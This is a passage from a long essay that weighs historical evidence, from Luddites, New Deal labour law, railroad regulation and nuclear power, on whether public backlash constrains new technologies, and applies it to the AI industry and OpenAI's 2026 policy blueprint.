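Aidt and colleagues quote a sceptic, Roger Congleton, who pointed out that countries adopted liberal reforms through their existing constitutional procedures, and that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. They themselves call the threat of revolution one cause among several. Acemoglu lists theories that need no threat. Some elites, for example, may have widened the vote because patronage politics was costing them money, or as part of a profitable investment in an educated workforce. Acemoglu and Robinson also concede that their account fits the extension of the vote to men better than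 its extension to women.

The larger difficulty is that opponents of a technology today can usually vote already, which gives them a legal way to exert influence that the citizens in the model lack. The history of poor relief in the United States is a closer comparison, since most of the people involved lived under an elected government.

### Poor relief and riots

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), the political scientist Frances Fox Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward argued that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to disorder and cut it back once order returns. In *Poor Relief and the Dramaturgy of Work*, they explain the cuts by arguing that the powerful go back to worrying about how to make people work when the danger of unrest has passed.

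Their first example was the Depression. Unemployed people marched and fought evictions in the early 1930s, and in 1933 the federal government began to pay for relief on a large scale. Two years later President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the federal government had to stop providing relief. It offered public jobs to some of the unemployed and left the others to the states. Their second example was the 1960s, when the number of families on the main welfare programme more than doubled. Most of the increase came after 1964, in the years when riots broke out in black neighbourhoods across the country.

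Albritton (1979), in *Social Amelioration through Mass Insurgency?*, reexamined the data Piven and Cloward had used and did not find the link they claimed between disorder and growing welfare rolls. The British Association for American Studies, in a pamphlet on the history of American welfare, attributes the growth to a mix of social, economic and political forces.

Other researchers did find a link, but a less direct one. Sanford Schram and Patrick Turbett argued in 1983 that the riots first led Washington to loosen the rules, and that the states with the most rioting then enrolled the most people. A study of only direct local responses could miss this. In 1997 Richard Fording found that the effect of black insurgency on welfare depended on electoral conditions, including whether black residents had access to the vote. On balance, later studies support the claim that turmoil helped the poor.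 Fording's result suggests that it helped most where black residents could also vote, which is a more modest claim than Piven and Cloward's.

The evidence that relief shrinks when order returns is weaker. The United States saw nothing like the 1960s riots in the two decades after the book appeared, yet the main welfare programme supported about 11 million people through most of that time. Relief did shrink somewhat, because legislators let inflation cut the value of a typical benefit by more than a third. But Congress did not abolish the programme until 1996, almost thirty years after the worst riots. If fear alone had kept the rolls high, they should have fallen much sooner. The delay is easier to explain with Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that a legal right can outlast the threat that led to it.

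### The New Deal labour settlement

Supporters of the revolutionary-pressure view most often cite the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s. In June 1933 Congress passed a recovery law whose section 7(a) gave employees the right to organise and bargain collectively, but there was almost no means of enforcing it. Many employers refused to deal with unions, or set up unions that they controlled.

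About 1.5 million workers went on strike in 1934. In Toledo, Ohio, the National Guard killed two people outside a car-parts factory. Police in Minneapolis fired on striking truck drivers. In San Francisco, police killed two men during a dock strike, and unions responded with a general strike that shut down much of the city for four days. In September, some 400,000 textile workers from New England to the Deep South walked out.

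On 5 July 1935 Roosevelt signed the National Labor Relations Act, usually called the Wagner Act after its sponsor, Senator Robert Wagner of New York. It prohibited employers from firing people for joining a union and required them to bargain with any union that a majority of workers chose. It also created a permanent board to run the elections and hear complaints. This was the kind of institution needed under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because it gave workers who had been able to stop a city for four days a right they could use even when no strike was under way.

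The Act's opening section supports more than one explanation. In it, Congress warned that employers who refuse to bargain cause strikes and "industrial strife or unrest". But Congress had a legal reason to emphasise strikes, because its authority over factories rested on its power to protect interstate commerce. In the same section, it also argued that workers' weak bargaining power keeps wages low and so makes depressions worse.

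Political scientists have argued over which cause mattered most. In 1989 Michael Goldfield gave the main credit to militant workers and the radicals who organised them. In reply, Theda Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold gave more weight to the congressional elections of November 1934 and to the experience Wagner and his allies had gained on the early labour boards.

The dates partly support Skocpol and Finegold. Wagner introduced his first bill in March 1934, before the worst confrontations. In June, with the San Francisco dock strike in its second month, Congress passed only a weak resolution that let the president set up temporary boards. The strong law followed a year later, after voters had enlarged the Democratic majorities in both houses.

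*Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique in the magazine Dissent of Piven and Cloward's later work on protest, objects that they concentrate on four violent strikes of 1934 and leave out the quarrel between federal agencies over what section 7(a) meant. It still holds that the strikes compelled the federal government to intervene and so to clarify its policy. On this account, the strikes made labour law urgent, and a strong law then became possible because of the election.

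The economic crisis makes it harder to divide the credit this way. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) point out in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that people have less to lose from a revolt during a recession. The Depression could therefore have made strikers more threatening, turned voters against employers and made higher wages look like sound recovery policy, all in the same year.

The strikers' own experience does not fit a simple story about fear. The textile strike, the largest of 1934, failed. The union called it off after three weeks, and mills refused to take back thousands of strikers. Many employers ignored the Wagner Act until 1937. That year, car workers occupying General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, won union recognition, and two months later the Supreme Court upheld the Act. Disorder may have done more to make employers obey the law than to make Congress pass it. After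 the largest strike wave in the country's history in 1946, voters elected a Republican Congress, which passed the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 and took back some of what unions had won.

### OpenAI's New Deal and a reply

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published the thirteen-page blueprint that proposed a public wealth fund and a four-day week. The announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), called the ideas "a starting point for discussion" and offered research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's own models, and a workshop in Washington. More than 400 people and groups had responded by June.

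In a passage that Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the blueprint credits the New Deal and the Progressive Era, a period of reform around the start of the twentieth century, with having "helped modernize the social contract" for an age of electricity and mass production. It says they did so through labour protections, safety standards and social safety nets. The passage mentions "mediating between capital and labor" but does not mention strikes.

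Manidis (2026) replied the same day in *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, arguing that the New Deal was a settlement that workers forced on industry after decades of bloodshed. He wrote that industries accepted it because of organisation, electoral power and "the credible threat of violence". In the essay he describes himself as "unabashedly pro-AI" and says that he has no sympathy with terror. He founded ScienceIO, which built language models for health care and which Veradigm bought in 2024, according to the online profile *Will Manidis (@WillManidis)*.

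Manidis's best criticism is that the blueprint does not commit OpenAI to paying any particular amount. It suggests only that policymakers could raise taxes on capital and that companies could help fund a public wealth fund. He contrasts these suggestions with the rules in Norway, which taxes oil at about 78 percent, and Alaska, whose constitution sets aside a quarter of its mineral royalties. He also notes that OpenAI removed its own cap on investors' profits when it restructured in October 2025. OpenAI had made that commitment for the public's benefit but abandoned it because it needed capital.

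Manidis takes the relief-valve view when he urges AI companies to accept costly limits now, before their "window" closes. He says that the railroad owners who survived the populist backlash were those who accepted rate regulation early. This advice is hard to reconcile with his claim that American companies have never voluntarily shared productivity gains. If he is right about that, few of his readers in the industry will follow the advice.

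Other critics had different reasons to doubt OpenAI's motives. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who said such large changes would not simply emerge and called the document cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked the document's ideas on audits and incident reports, but pointed out that Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, was campaigning against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law.

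The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* read the blueprint as an appeal to the party that might win the midterm elections. If so, the company was responding to voters rather than to a threat of violence. *Welcome to the Machine*, from the free-market think tank CEI, objected to the model itself and accused OpenAI of overlooking the failures of progressive policy.

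### Laws that passed without a threat of violence

Some of Manidis's examples count against the claim that violence was necessary, or that it was enough. He cites the battle of Blair Mountain in 1921, when ten thousand armed miners fought for five days in West Virginia. The miners lost, their union collapsed in much of the state, and Congress did not give them a general right to organise for another twelve years. The Homestead steel strike of 1892, which he also cites, ended in defeat for the workers.

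The Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911 killed 146 garment workers in New York behind locked doors. The state legislature set up a commission, and within four years the state had passed more than thirty laws on fire safety, working hours and factory conditions. Garment workers had struck in 1909 and marched after the fire, and the Democrats who ran the legislature wanted their votes, but nobody feared an armed uprising. The steamboat laws came about in much the same way.

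Congress passed the food and drug law of 1906 and the car safety law of 1966 after journalists and campaigners publicised the dangers, again without any prospect of revolt. The same is true of recent laws on AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the safety and transparency law that Bores sponsored. Manidis himself reports that Virginia now requires large data centres to pay for the extra electricity capacity they need, and that South Dakota's legislature protected the right of towns to refuse them. He attributes such legislation to crowded public meetings and worries about electricity bills.

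The strict version of the revolutionary-pressure view, that only the threat of serious disorder wins limits, is therefore false. A looser version, that people need organisation or votes, is easier to defend but much less informative, because passing a law in a democracy always takes votes, and politicians are also expected to listen to voters under the relief-valve view.

A better version would account for how much a law burdens the industry. Most of the laws that passed without a threat placed little burden on the industry as a whole. The government paid for steamboat inspections, and a transparency law mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. The Wagner Act changed who held power inside every large factory, and employers fought it for years. This version implies that AI companies will accept disclosure rules fairly easily, while a wealth fund that takes a large share of their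 profits will need much stronger pressure.

Norway's oil tax shows that this pressure does not have to come from a crowd. The tax is about as high as a tax can be, and Manidis says the oil companies accepted it because the alternative was nationalisation. The state controlled the oil, and the companies could not move it elsewhere. American towns and states have no such power over AI models, but they control the land and permits that data centres need.

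## The case that backlash changes little: defeat, fading attention and capture

Many industries have come through a public backlash more or less unharmed. Some defeated their opponents outright, some waited until the public lost interest, and others accepted a law and then captured it, making it serve them. Both analogies, by contrast, assume that public anger eventually makes a difference, whether legislators respond to it early or owners give way to it late.

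### The defeat of the Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. They took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably legendary apprentice said to have smashed two knitting frames in 1779. The attacks began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread in 1812 to the woollen districts of Yorkshire and the cotton towns of Lancashire. The knitters had used frames for generations and objected mainly to employers who made shoddy stockings on them with cheap, untrained labour. Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed finished cloth with heavy hand shears, faced a machine that could replace them.

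These workers also tried to use the law. The croppers wanted Parliament to enforce old statutes that restricted machinery in the woollen trade, but Parliament repealed them in 1809. In 1812 the knitters' committee got a bill against some of their employers' practices through the House of Commons, but the House of Lords rejected it.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts that the government responded to the violence by sending around 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and that Parliament voted overwhelmingly to make machine-breaking a capital crime. Lord Byron was one of the few to object, in his first speech to the Lords. In April 1812 some 150 men attacked Rawfolds Mill in Yorkshire, where the owner and a few soldiers were waiting. The attackers fled after the defenders fatally wounded two of them. Later that month Luddites shot dead another manufacturer,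 William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. Attacks resumed in the Midlands in 1816, and more executions followed in 1817.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that the Luddites were defeated because the people who gained from the machines greatly outnumbered those who lost out, and gained enough to ignore them. The textile industry employed as many as a million people, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites, and most bands had fewer than a dozen members. They were mainly skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships and believed that this entitled them to a living. Unskilled labourers had never had such protection, so its loss meant little to them. Almost everybody bought cloth, and the machines made it cheaper.

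This explanation fits the long run better than 1812. Wages lagged behind productivity for about three decades before the 1840s, a period economic historians call Engels' Pause, so most working people had not yet gained much. Few of them could vote, so Parliament had no need to weigh their interests. The government stopped the Luddites with troops and executions. The majority contributed to the defeat mainly by not joining the rising, which kept it small enough for an army to contain.

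Transformer predicts that the economic backlash against AI will go the same way and be "noisy, full of drama and ultimately fruitless". If AI does more legal work, junior lawyers will have fewer openings, but everyone else will pay lower legal fees. Few groups of workers have ever blocked a new technology entirely, even when they belonged to a social elite.

The article also contains much of the counterargument. The lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers who now fear for their work make up a larger share of the population than ever before and have an outsized influence on politics and the media, two advantages the Luddites lacked. A reader's comment below the article adds that displaced workers used to find jobs in new sectors, but AI may be able to do those jobs too. If so, the losers might eventually outnumber the winners.

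Some supporters of AI take the threat more seriously than Transformer does. Solon, in *Preparing for AI Counterrevolution*, expects displaced professionals and indebted graduates to form a "potentially powerful coalition of the harmed". He cites the precedent of William Jennings Bryan, who ran for president in 1896, 1900 and 1908 with the support of people angry at big business and lost each time. By 1914 much of Bryan's programme was law, including a federal income tax and the direct election of senators. Solon deplores this and wants the AI industry to organise the roughly 58 percent of American households that own shares, in effect to make sure that people who gain from AI know it.

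Bryan's career also shows that Transformer's standard for success is too strict. A movement can change the rules without blocking a technology or winning a single national election. Parliament later limited working hours in the textile mills through the Factory Acts, without banning the machines. The Swing rioters of 1830, who attacked threshing machines, have a better claim than the Luddites to have achieved something. The Luddites' defeat is strong evidence that a small group without votes or allies cannot force a country to abandon a technology, but much weaker evidence about whether a movement in a democracy can win legal limits on one.

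### Fading attention

Most backlashes end less violently. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public concern rises and falls in an article on environmentalism called "Up and Down with Ecology". Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list the five stages:

1. **The pre-problem stage.** The harm already exists and may alarm experts, but most people have not noticed it.
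2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A trigger event brings the problem to public notice, and people are confident that they can solve it quickly.
3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People find out that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Gradual decline of public interest.** Some people are discouraged and others are bored, and by now a different issue has reached the second stage.
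5. **The post-problem stage.** The issue gets only occasional attention, though any agencies and laws that it produced are still there.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to follow this course if it hurt only a minority, if its cause benefited a majority or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold an audience. The unguarded factory machines of the nineteenth century would have met all three conditions, but a nuclear accident does not meet the third, because it is dramatic enough to hold people's attention.

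The earlier arithmetic, in which anger grew by 10 units a year and upheaval followed at 60, assumed that nobody forgets. Suppose instead that people lose a tenth of their accumulated anger every year. The burst then comes in year 9 instead of year 6. If they lose a fifth, anger levels off at 50, because at that level the 10 units that people forget each year match the 10 new ones, and the boiler never bursts. With g again the yearly growth and B the bursting point, waiting works whenever the share forgotten each year is larger than

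g / B,

which here is one sixth. An industry that expects the public to forget this quickly has little reason to concede anything. It is taking a risk, however, since an accident that added 15 units would push anger from 50 to 65.

Downs based the cycle on observation and did not test it with figures. Peters and Hogwood tested a version of it by recording every change in the structure of the American federal government from March 1933 to July 1982. They sorted the 2,071 changes, which included new organisations, replacements and abolitions, by policy area. Nearly every area had a clear peak decade, but activity did not fall back to its old level afterwards. In five areas where they could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. Welfare, for example, had about nine changes a decade in the three decades before its 1960s peak and 25 in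 the 1970s.

The 66 percent is probably too high. The study's "1970s" run to the middle of 1982, while its "1930s" begin in 1933, which exaggerates later activity. Transport, one of the five areas, was only slightly busier after its peak. Housing is not among the five, though it also peaked early enough for a comparison, and it was no busier afterward. Even so, welfare activity would have about doubled after allowing for the longer decade, and none of these areas shows government forgetting an issue as completely as the public might.

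Downs's own example, the environment, shows this best. Peters and Hogwood found no changes in government environmental organisations before 1960, 11 in the 1960s and 22 in the 1970s. The most changes therefore came after the decade when the public was most likely to name the environment as the country's most important problem. Their data end too early to show what happened next, but three laws that Congress passed in the period, the Clean Air Act (1970), the Clean Water Act (1972) and the Endangered Species Act (1973), are still in force.

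Environmental concern may be an unusually favourable example. Power Line, a conservative blog that has written about the slow death of the environmental movement, notes that Downs expected this concern to last longer than most because pollution was visible and affected nearly everyone. But Downs also thought that problems that had been through the cycle almost always received more attention afterwards than before they were discovered.

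Fading attention therefore protects an industry mainly if it comes before a law passes. Companies that expect attention to fade have good reason to ask for further study, or for a vote after the next election. In the United States, opposition to AI data centres was still growing in 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that 61 percent of adults opposed having them in their area, up from 49 percent that spring.

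### Stigler's theory of capture

A law that outlasts public interest may still do little good, because the companies it regulates have every reason to keep watching the regulator after the public stops. The Chicago economist George Stigler went further in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually want regulation and acquire it, and that it is then "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

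ProMarket (2022) traces the idea to Stigler's earlier work with Claire Friedland on electricity companies. In 1962 they compared states that regulated electricity prices with states that did not, and found no evidence that regulation had made electricity cheaper. Economists then had to explain what regulators were doing if they were not protecting consumers. In Chicago Booth Review (1993), the economist Sam Peltzman names that study and the 1971 article as the two works with which Stigler changed the economics of regulation.

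Stigler's explanation starts from the state's power to force people to do things, which no company has. An industry can use that power to obtain four things: money, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back rival products or support complementary ones, and fixed prices. Limits on new competitors avoid a drawback of money, which is that new firms will enter the industry to share it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies had fallen steadily, even though the freight they carried had grown enormously and more than 5,000 applications for licences arrived every year.

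Voters put up with this because each loses so little. Stigler put the cost of American quotas on imported oil at $5 billion a year or more. That was about $25 a person at the time, too little to give most voters a reason to study oil policy. An oil refiner with a share of the proceeds could afford lawyers and campaign contributions.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the country, limits were looser in states where many farmers owned trucks, where the roads were good, and where railroads specialised in long journeys on which trucks could not compete. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George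 J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report that safety could also explain the last of these findings, because thinly populated states have both longer rail journeys and fewer people whom heavy trucks could endanger.

Carrigan and Coglianese raise a bigger problem, which is that events soon went against the theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, removing the barriers to entry that Stigler thought industries would defend. The environmental and consumer movements had meanwhile won extensive new rules that industry opposed. Peltzman's later version of the theory explains such laws better. In it, a regulator wants political support from everyone with an interest in the outcome, so consumers receive something and the industry never gets all it wants. If so, an angry public gets a lot while it is paying attention,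 and less as it loses interest.

Groups other than companies can also use regulation for private ends. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) mentions property owners who use it to block dense housing or a wind farm. Transformer expects the many who gain a little from a technology to outweigh the few who lose a lot, whereas Stigler would expect a small group with a great deal at stake to win. The Luddites were such a group, but they faced factory owners who were fewer still and far richer. Doctors and lawyers are better placed to resist AI because licensing laws already limit who may do their work. Stigler suspected that such laws exist to keep out competitors, but Carrigan and Coglianese report that he found only "a modicum" of evidence for this.

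### Railroads from the Grangers to the Hepburn Act

Historians and economists have argued more about capture in the American railroads than in any other industry. Until the 1870s railroads expanded with public land grants and almost no regulation. Speculation and unequal rates then turned the public against them, according to Gordon in *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. Farmers organised in the Grange, a national association, and Midwestern legislatures began to set maximum rates through laws that became known as the Granger laws.

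The owners went to court. In Munn v. Illinois (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a state law on the prices Chicago's grain warehouses charged, ruling that a state may regulate a private business in which the public has an interest. Justice Stephen Field dissented. He thought that controlling a company's rates amounted to confiscating its property, according to lecture notes on the site Voteview. The railroads won in 1886, when the Court ruled in the Wabash case that only Congress could regulate traffic between states.

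Congress had been voting on railroad regulation since 1874 without result. Now its two houses reached a compromise within six weeks, and the Interstate Commerce Act became law in February 1887. It required railroads to publish their rates and to keep them "reasonable and just". It banned both rebates to favoured customers and pools, in which competing railroads shared out their revenue so that none had a reason to cut prices. Railroads could no longer charge more for a shorter journey than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. The act created an Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules. Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, note that Congress could have relied on shippers' lawsuits instead, and that a commission was likely to be friendlier to the railroads.

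The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* presents the law as a response to decades of public demand, but the historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that railroad managers had wanted federal regulation all along. Their private pools kept collapsing because members cheated, and they hoped Washington would stop the price wars and protect them from hostile state legislatures. Although Kolko wrote from the left, some free-market writers have adopted his argument. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* quotes a contemporary statement that managers generally favoured a confederation of railroads "under governmental sanction and control". It also traces an 1876 bill against rebates back to Pennsylvania's independent oil producers, who had business reasons for wanting it.

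An obvious problem for Kolko is that the Act banned pools, which many managers wanted the government to enforce. But in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) used the rule on short journeys to work out another way railroads might have gained.

Suppose a railroad charges $10 a ton from a country town where it has no competitor, and $6 a ton for the longer journey from Chicago, where it has several. Under the Act, the railroad may not charge the town more than Chicago. It could cut the town's rate to $6, but it would rather charge both $8. Its competitors serve country towns of their own, so they have the same reason to avoid a price war in Chicago. At $8, the town's shippers pay less than before and Chicago's pay more, while the railroad's profit may rise or fall.

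Rates did move in these directions after 1887. To test whether railroads gained overall, Gilligan and colleagues examined share prices around the Wabash ruling and during the commission's first months, adjusting for general market conditions. Shares in coal companies, which shipped much of their freight over short distances, rose by about 16 percent over the two events. Shares in five groups of railroads rose by between 2 and 13 percent, though only two of these increases were statistically significant. Railroads that faced little competition gained the most. Those whose private price agreements kept breaking down gained no more than the others, although Kolko's argument implies that they should have been the main winners.

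The Act therefore probably helped the railroads and many of the customers who had complained about them. Only the long-distance shippers clearly lost. Poole and Rosenthal give another reason to doubt that any one interest secured the law. Members of Congress voted on it much as their general political positions would predict, and their districts' economic interests explained little more.

In the 1890s the Supreme Court greatly weakened the rule on short journeys. According to a 2015 article in the magazine Regulation, public pressure for a stronger law led to the Hepburn Act of 1906, although some economists of the time argued that unequal rates were often efficient. The Act let the commission set maximum rates after a complaint and, as Theodore Roosevelt put it in a speech of May 1907, gave it "absolute control over the accounts of railways". In the same speech, quoted in dwkcommentaries'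 *President Theodore Roosevelt's "Decoration Day" Speech About the Railroads (May 30, 1907)*, he promised that "every honestly managed railway will gain and not lose" by federal regulation. This is weak support for Kolko's argument, because a president would say this to reassure investors whether or not it was true.

Investors seem to have needed the reassurance. President William McKinley's assassination in September 1901 made Roosevelt president. *From Plutocracy to Progressivism*, an economic study of the assassination, found that companies on the New York Stock Exchange lost an average of 6.2 percent of their value after the shooting. Some of that fall may have been shock, but it gives no sign that big business welcomed reform.

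The best evidence against Kolko is how the commission used its new powers. Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, found that between 1910 and 1917 the commission repeatedly refused to let railroads raise their rates despite rising costs. Several of these refusals caused railroad shares to fall. They rose sharply in 1917 when the federal government took over the railroads, so investors apparently preferred nationalisation to regulation by the commission.

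Capture is easier to find later in the commission's history. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucks under the commission at the railroads' urging, and the commission then issued so few new licences that it protected established trucking companies from competition. Those companies fought to keep the system when Congress dismantled it in 1980. The railroads mostly welcomed their own deregulation that year. Freight rates and train accidents have fallen steeply since, according to *Slow Train Coming?*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours free markets. Over its first century the commission helped farmers, left railroads short of revenue and protected truckers, so no single account of whom regulation serves fits its whole record.

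### The meat law of 1906

Kolko made a similar claim about meat inspection. Early in 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel set in Chicago's slaughterhouses. Sinclair wanted readers to care about the workers, but they were more upset about what was in their meat. Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed that the plants were filthy. Senator Albert Beveridge drafted a bill that would have made the packers pay for federal inspection and date every can. Roosevelt signed a weaker version on 30 June.

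In Kolko's account, the biggest packers favoured inspection. They had dealt with federal inspectors since the 1890s, when European governments were refusing American pork. A government stamp helped them sell abroad, and they could absorb the cost of clean premises more easily than small firms could. The final law partly fits this account, because taxpayers paid for the inspectors and the law did not require packers to date their cans.

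But the packers had not asked for Beveridge's bill. They got these changes by fighting it through their allies in the House of Representatives while their sales were falling, and once they could no longer stop it, they worked to reduce what it would cost them. The law was also poorly designed to hurt small competitors, because it applied only to meat that crossed state or national borders. A slaughterhouse that sold only within its own state escaped federal inspection until 1967. The law gave consumers cleaner meat and gave the packers a stamp that reassured their customers. It did nothing for the workers Sinclair had written about, because the public had not been angry on their behalf.

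### How to tell capture from relief

Kolko relied heavily on what businessmen said in favour of regulation. Such statements do little to prove capture, because a manager may support a federal law only to avoid forty worse state laws. Higher profits do not prove capture either, since both railroads and their customers could gain from the Act of 1887. Looking at what happened after a law passed is more useful.

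| What to measure | Sign of relief | Sign of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | The customers who complained pay less than similar customers without the rule | Prices are as high as before, or higher |
| Entry | New firms keep arriving, and small ones have lighter duties | Existing firms hold nearly all the licences |
| Injuries | Harm falls faster than it was already falling | Harm follows its old trend |
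| Enforcement | Regulators refuse things that the industry badly wants | Regulators depend on the industry for money or future jobs |

By these measures, the 1838 steamboat law comes close to capture, because owners paid the inspectors and the explosion rate continued on its earlier trend. The 1852 law brought real relief. The railroad commission passed the enforcement test in 1910, but it had failed the entry test in trucking long before Stigler wrote.

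Each measure can mislead when used alone. Low prices can harm the public, because a railroad that cannot cover its costs will eventually neglect its track. A genuine safety rule may keep out small firms because safety is expensive, so a fall in the number of new firms is more suspicious when injuries have not fallen too. The timing of the measurement also matters, because a regulator can be strict for ten years and then defer to the industry for the next forty.

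Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects laws written specially for AI to fail such tests. He argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, and that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the resulting rules because they have far more at stake than any voter. He would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which no industry wrote for itself. The history of steamboats counts against this approach, since Congress had little success until it stopped relying mainly on juries and passed detailed rules about boilers. Dickinson's warning about large companies is more persuasive, but a legislature can respond to it by exempting small ones, as New York's RAISE Act does by covering only large developers of the most advanced models.

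Capture does not always protect an industry from backlash. In the 1970s, farmers in Minnesota opposed a high-voltage power line across their land, at first through meetings and formal complaints. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they lost faith in these when they concluded that special interests had already captured the county and utility commissions. They blocked construction with farm machinery and piles of manure. Some, who called themselves "bolt weevils", shot out thousands of glass insulators and toppled towers. The state sent in troopers and the power line went into service, but the farmers had delayed it for years.

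## The case that outrage destroys useful technologies: nuclear power and modified crops

The Minnesota farmers delayed one power line for a few years, but opponents of nuclear power and of genetically modified crops have, in some countries, ended a technology's use almost completely. Critics of backlash consider this its most damaging result. They argue that people react to a dramatic accident or an alarming story, and politicians then restrict the whole technology, including uses that were doing good. The losses can be large but are hard to see. Someone who dies of lung disease because a coal plant ran in place of a nuclear one will never know that was the cause, and farmers do not miss a seed that nobody developed. Because the people harmed do not protest, politicians feel little pressure to correct the mistake.

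The Economist made this argument about AI in June 2026. Its cover showed a robot with a spear through its head (Platformer, 2026). *AI-kritiken växer i styrka* (Stenlund, 2026), which summarised the case for Swedish readers, reported that protests had stopped American data-centre projects worth nearly $100 billion and that about 40 percent of American voters wanted to ban AI in most industries. The magazine feared that harsh limits would forfeit economic growth, new medicines and better public services, and that the West could lose its technological and military lead if Western countries slowed down while China kept investing.

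According to Stenlund, The Economist wanted governments to spread the gains from AI more widely, write clear rules against specific dangers such as cyberattacks, and collect better statistics on AI's effects. This is close to the relief-valve view, with a warning that the wrong sort of relief causes large losses. But these losses are forecasts. A data centre that one county refuses may be built in the next, and nobody knows which medicines a slower AI industry would fail to discover. Nuclear power and modified crops offer firmer evidence, because rich countries made opposite choices about them decades ago.

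### Nuclear power in four countries

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms to make heat, which drives a steam turbine. It releases almost no air pollution or carbon dioxide while running, but its waste stays dangerous for a very long time, and a serious accident can force the evacuation of the surrounding region. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, compares how countries weighed these benefits and risks.

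France built its reactors despite protests. After the oil crisis of 1973, Pierre Messmer's government announced a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, without a public or parliamentary debate. Opponents demonstrated in large numbers, and in 1977 a police grenade killed a protester near the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville. The government kept building, and reactors came to supply about 70 percent of France's electricity. Protesters did win at Plogoff in Brittany, where François Mitterrand cancelled a planned plant after he became president in 1981. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt attributed such differences between countries largely to their political institutions.

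Italy did the opposite. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, it held a referendum with three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won between 70 and 80 percent of the vote on each. The country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and began to plan new reactors. In June 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan. The €50 billion figure is weak evidence of Italy's losses because it comes from politicians who wanted to build reactors.

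In West Germany the movement grew out of a local fight. In February 1975, winegrowers, farmers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west. Police removed them, but some 28,000 people returned a few days later and took the site back. The reactor was never built. Veterans of this and similar campaigns helped found the Green Party, which entered the federal government with the Social Democrats in 1998. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated a timetable for closing existing ones by about 2022.

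Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended that timetable in 2010, but the Fukushima disaster the next year triggered a reversal. An estimated 250,000 Germans protested in the following days and weeks. Merkel almost immediately suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline. By the end of March, voters in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, had put the Greens in a position to lead its government. By the end of May, Merkel had returned to the 2022 deadline. Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the phase-out slightly, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023.

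The United States never banned nuclear power nationally, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but reactors became too expensive to build. AI Impacts reported in 2023 that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to finish as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. By then, utilities had completed or nearly completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Older plants still operate under legal constraints and supply about a fifth of the country's electricity, but the United States all but stopped building new ones for about three decades.

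Local opponents could also stop a plant that was already finished. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, cost roughly $6 billion. It could not operate commercially without an evacuation plan, which the county and the state's governor, Mario Cuomo, refused to help prepare. The plant closed in 1989, having never operated commercially.

### How changing the rules during construction raises costs

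The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and its predecessor required another safeguard each time they learned of a new way a reactor could fail. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The new requirements often applied to plants that were already half built. A 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, affected 88 reactors at some stage of permitting, construction or licensing.

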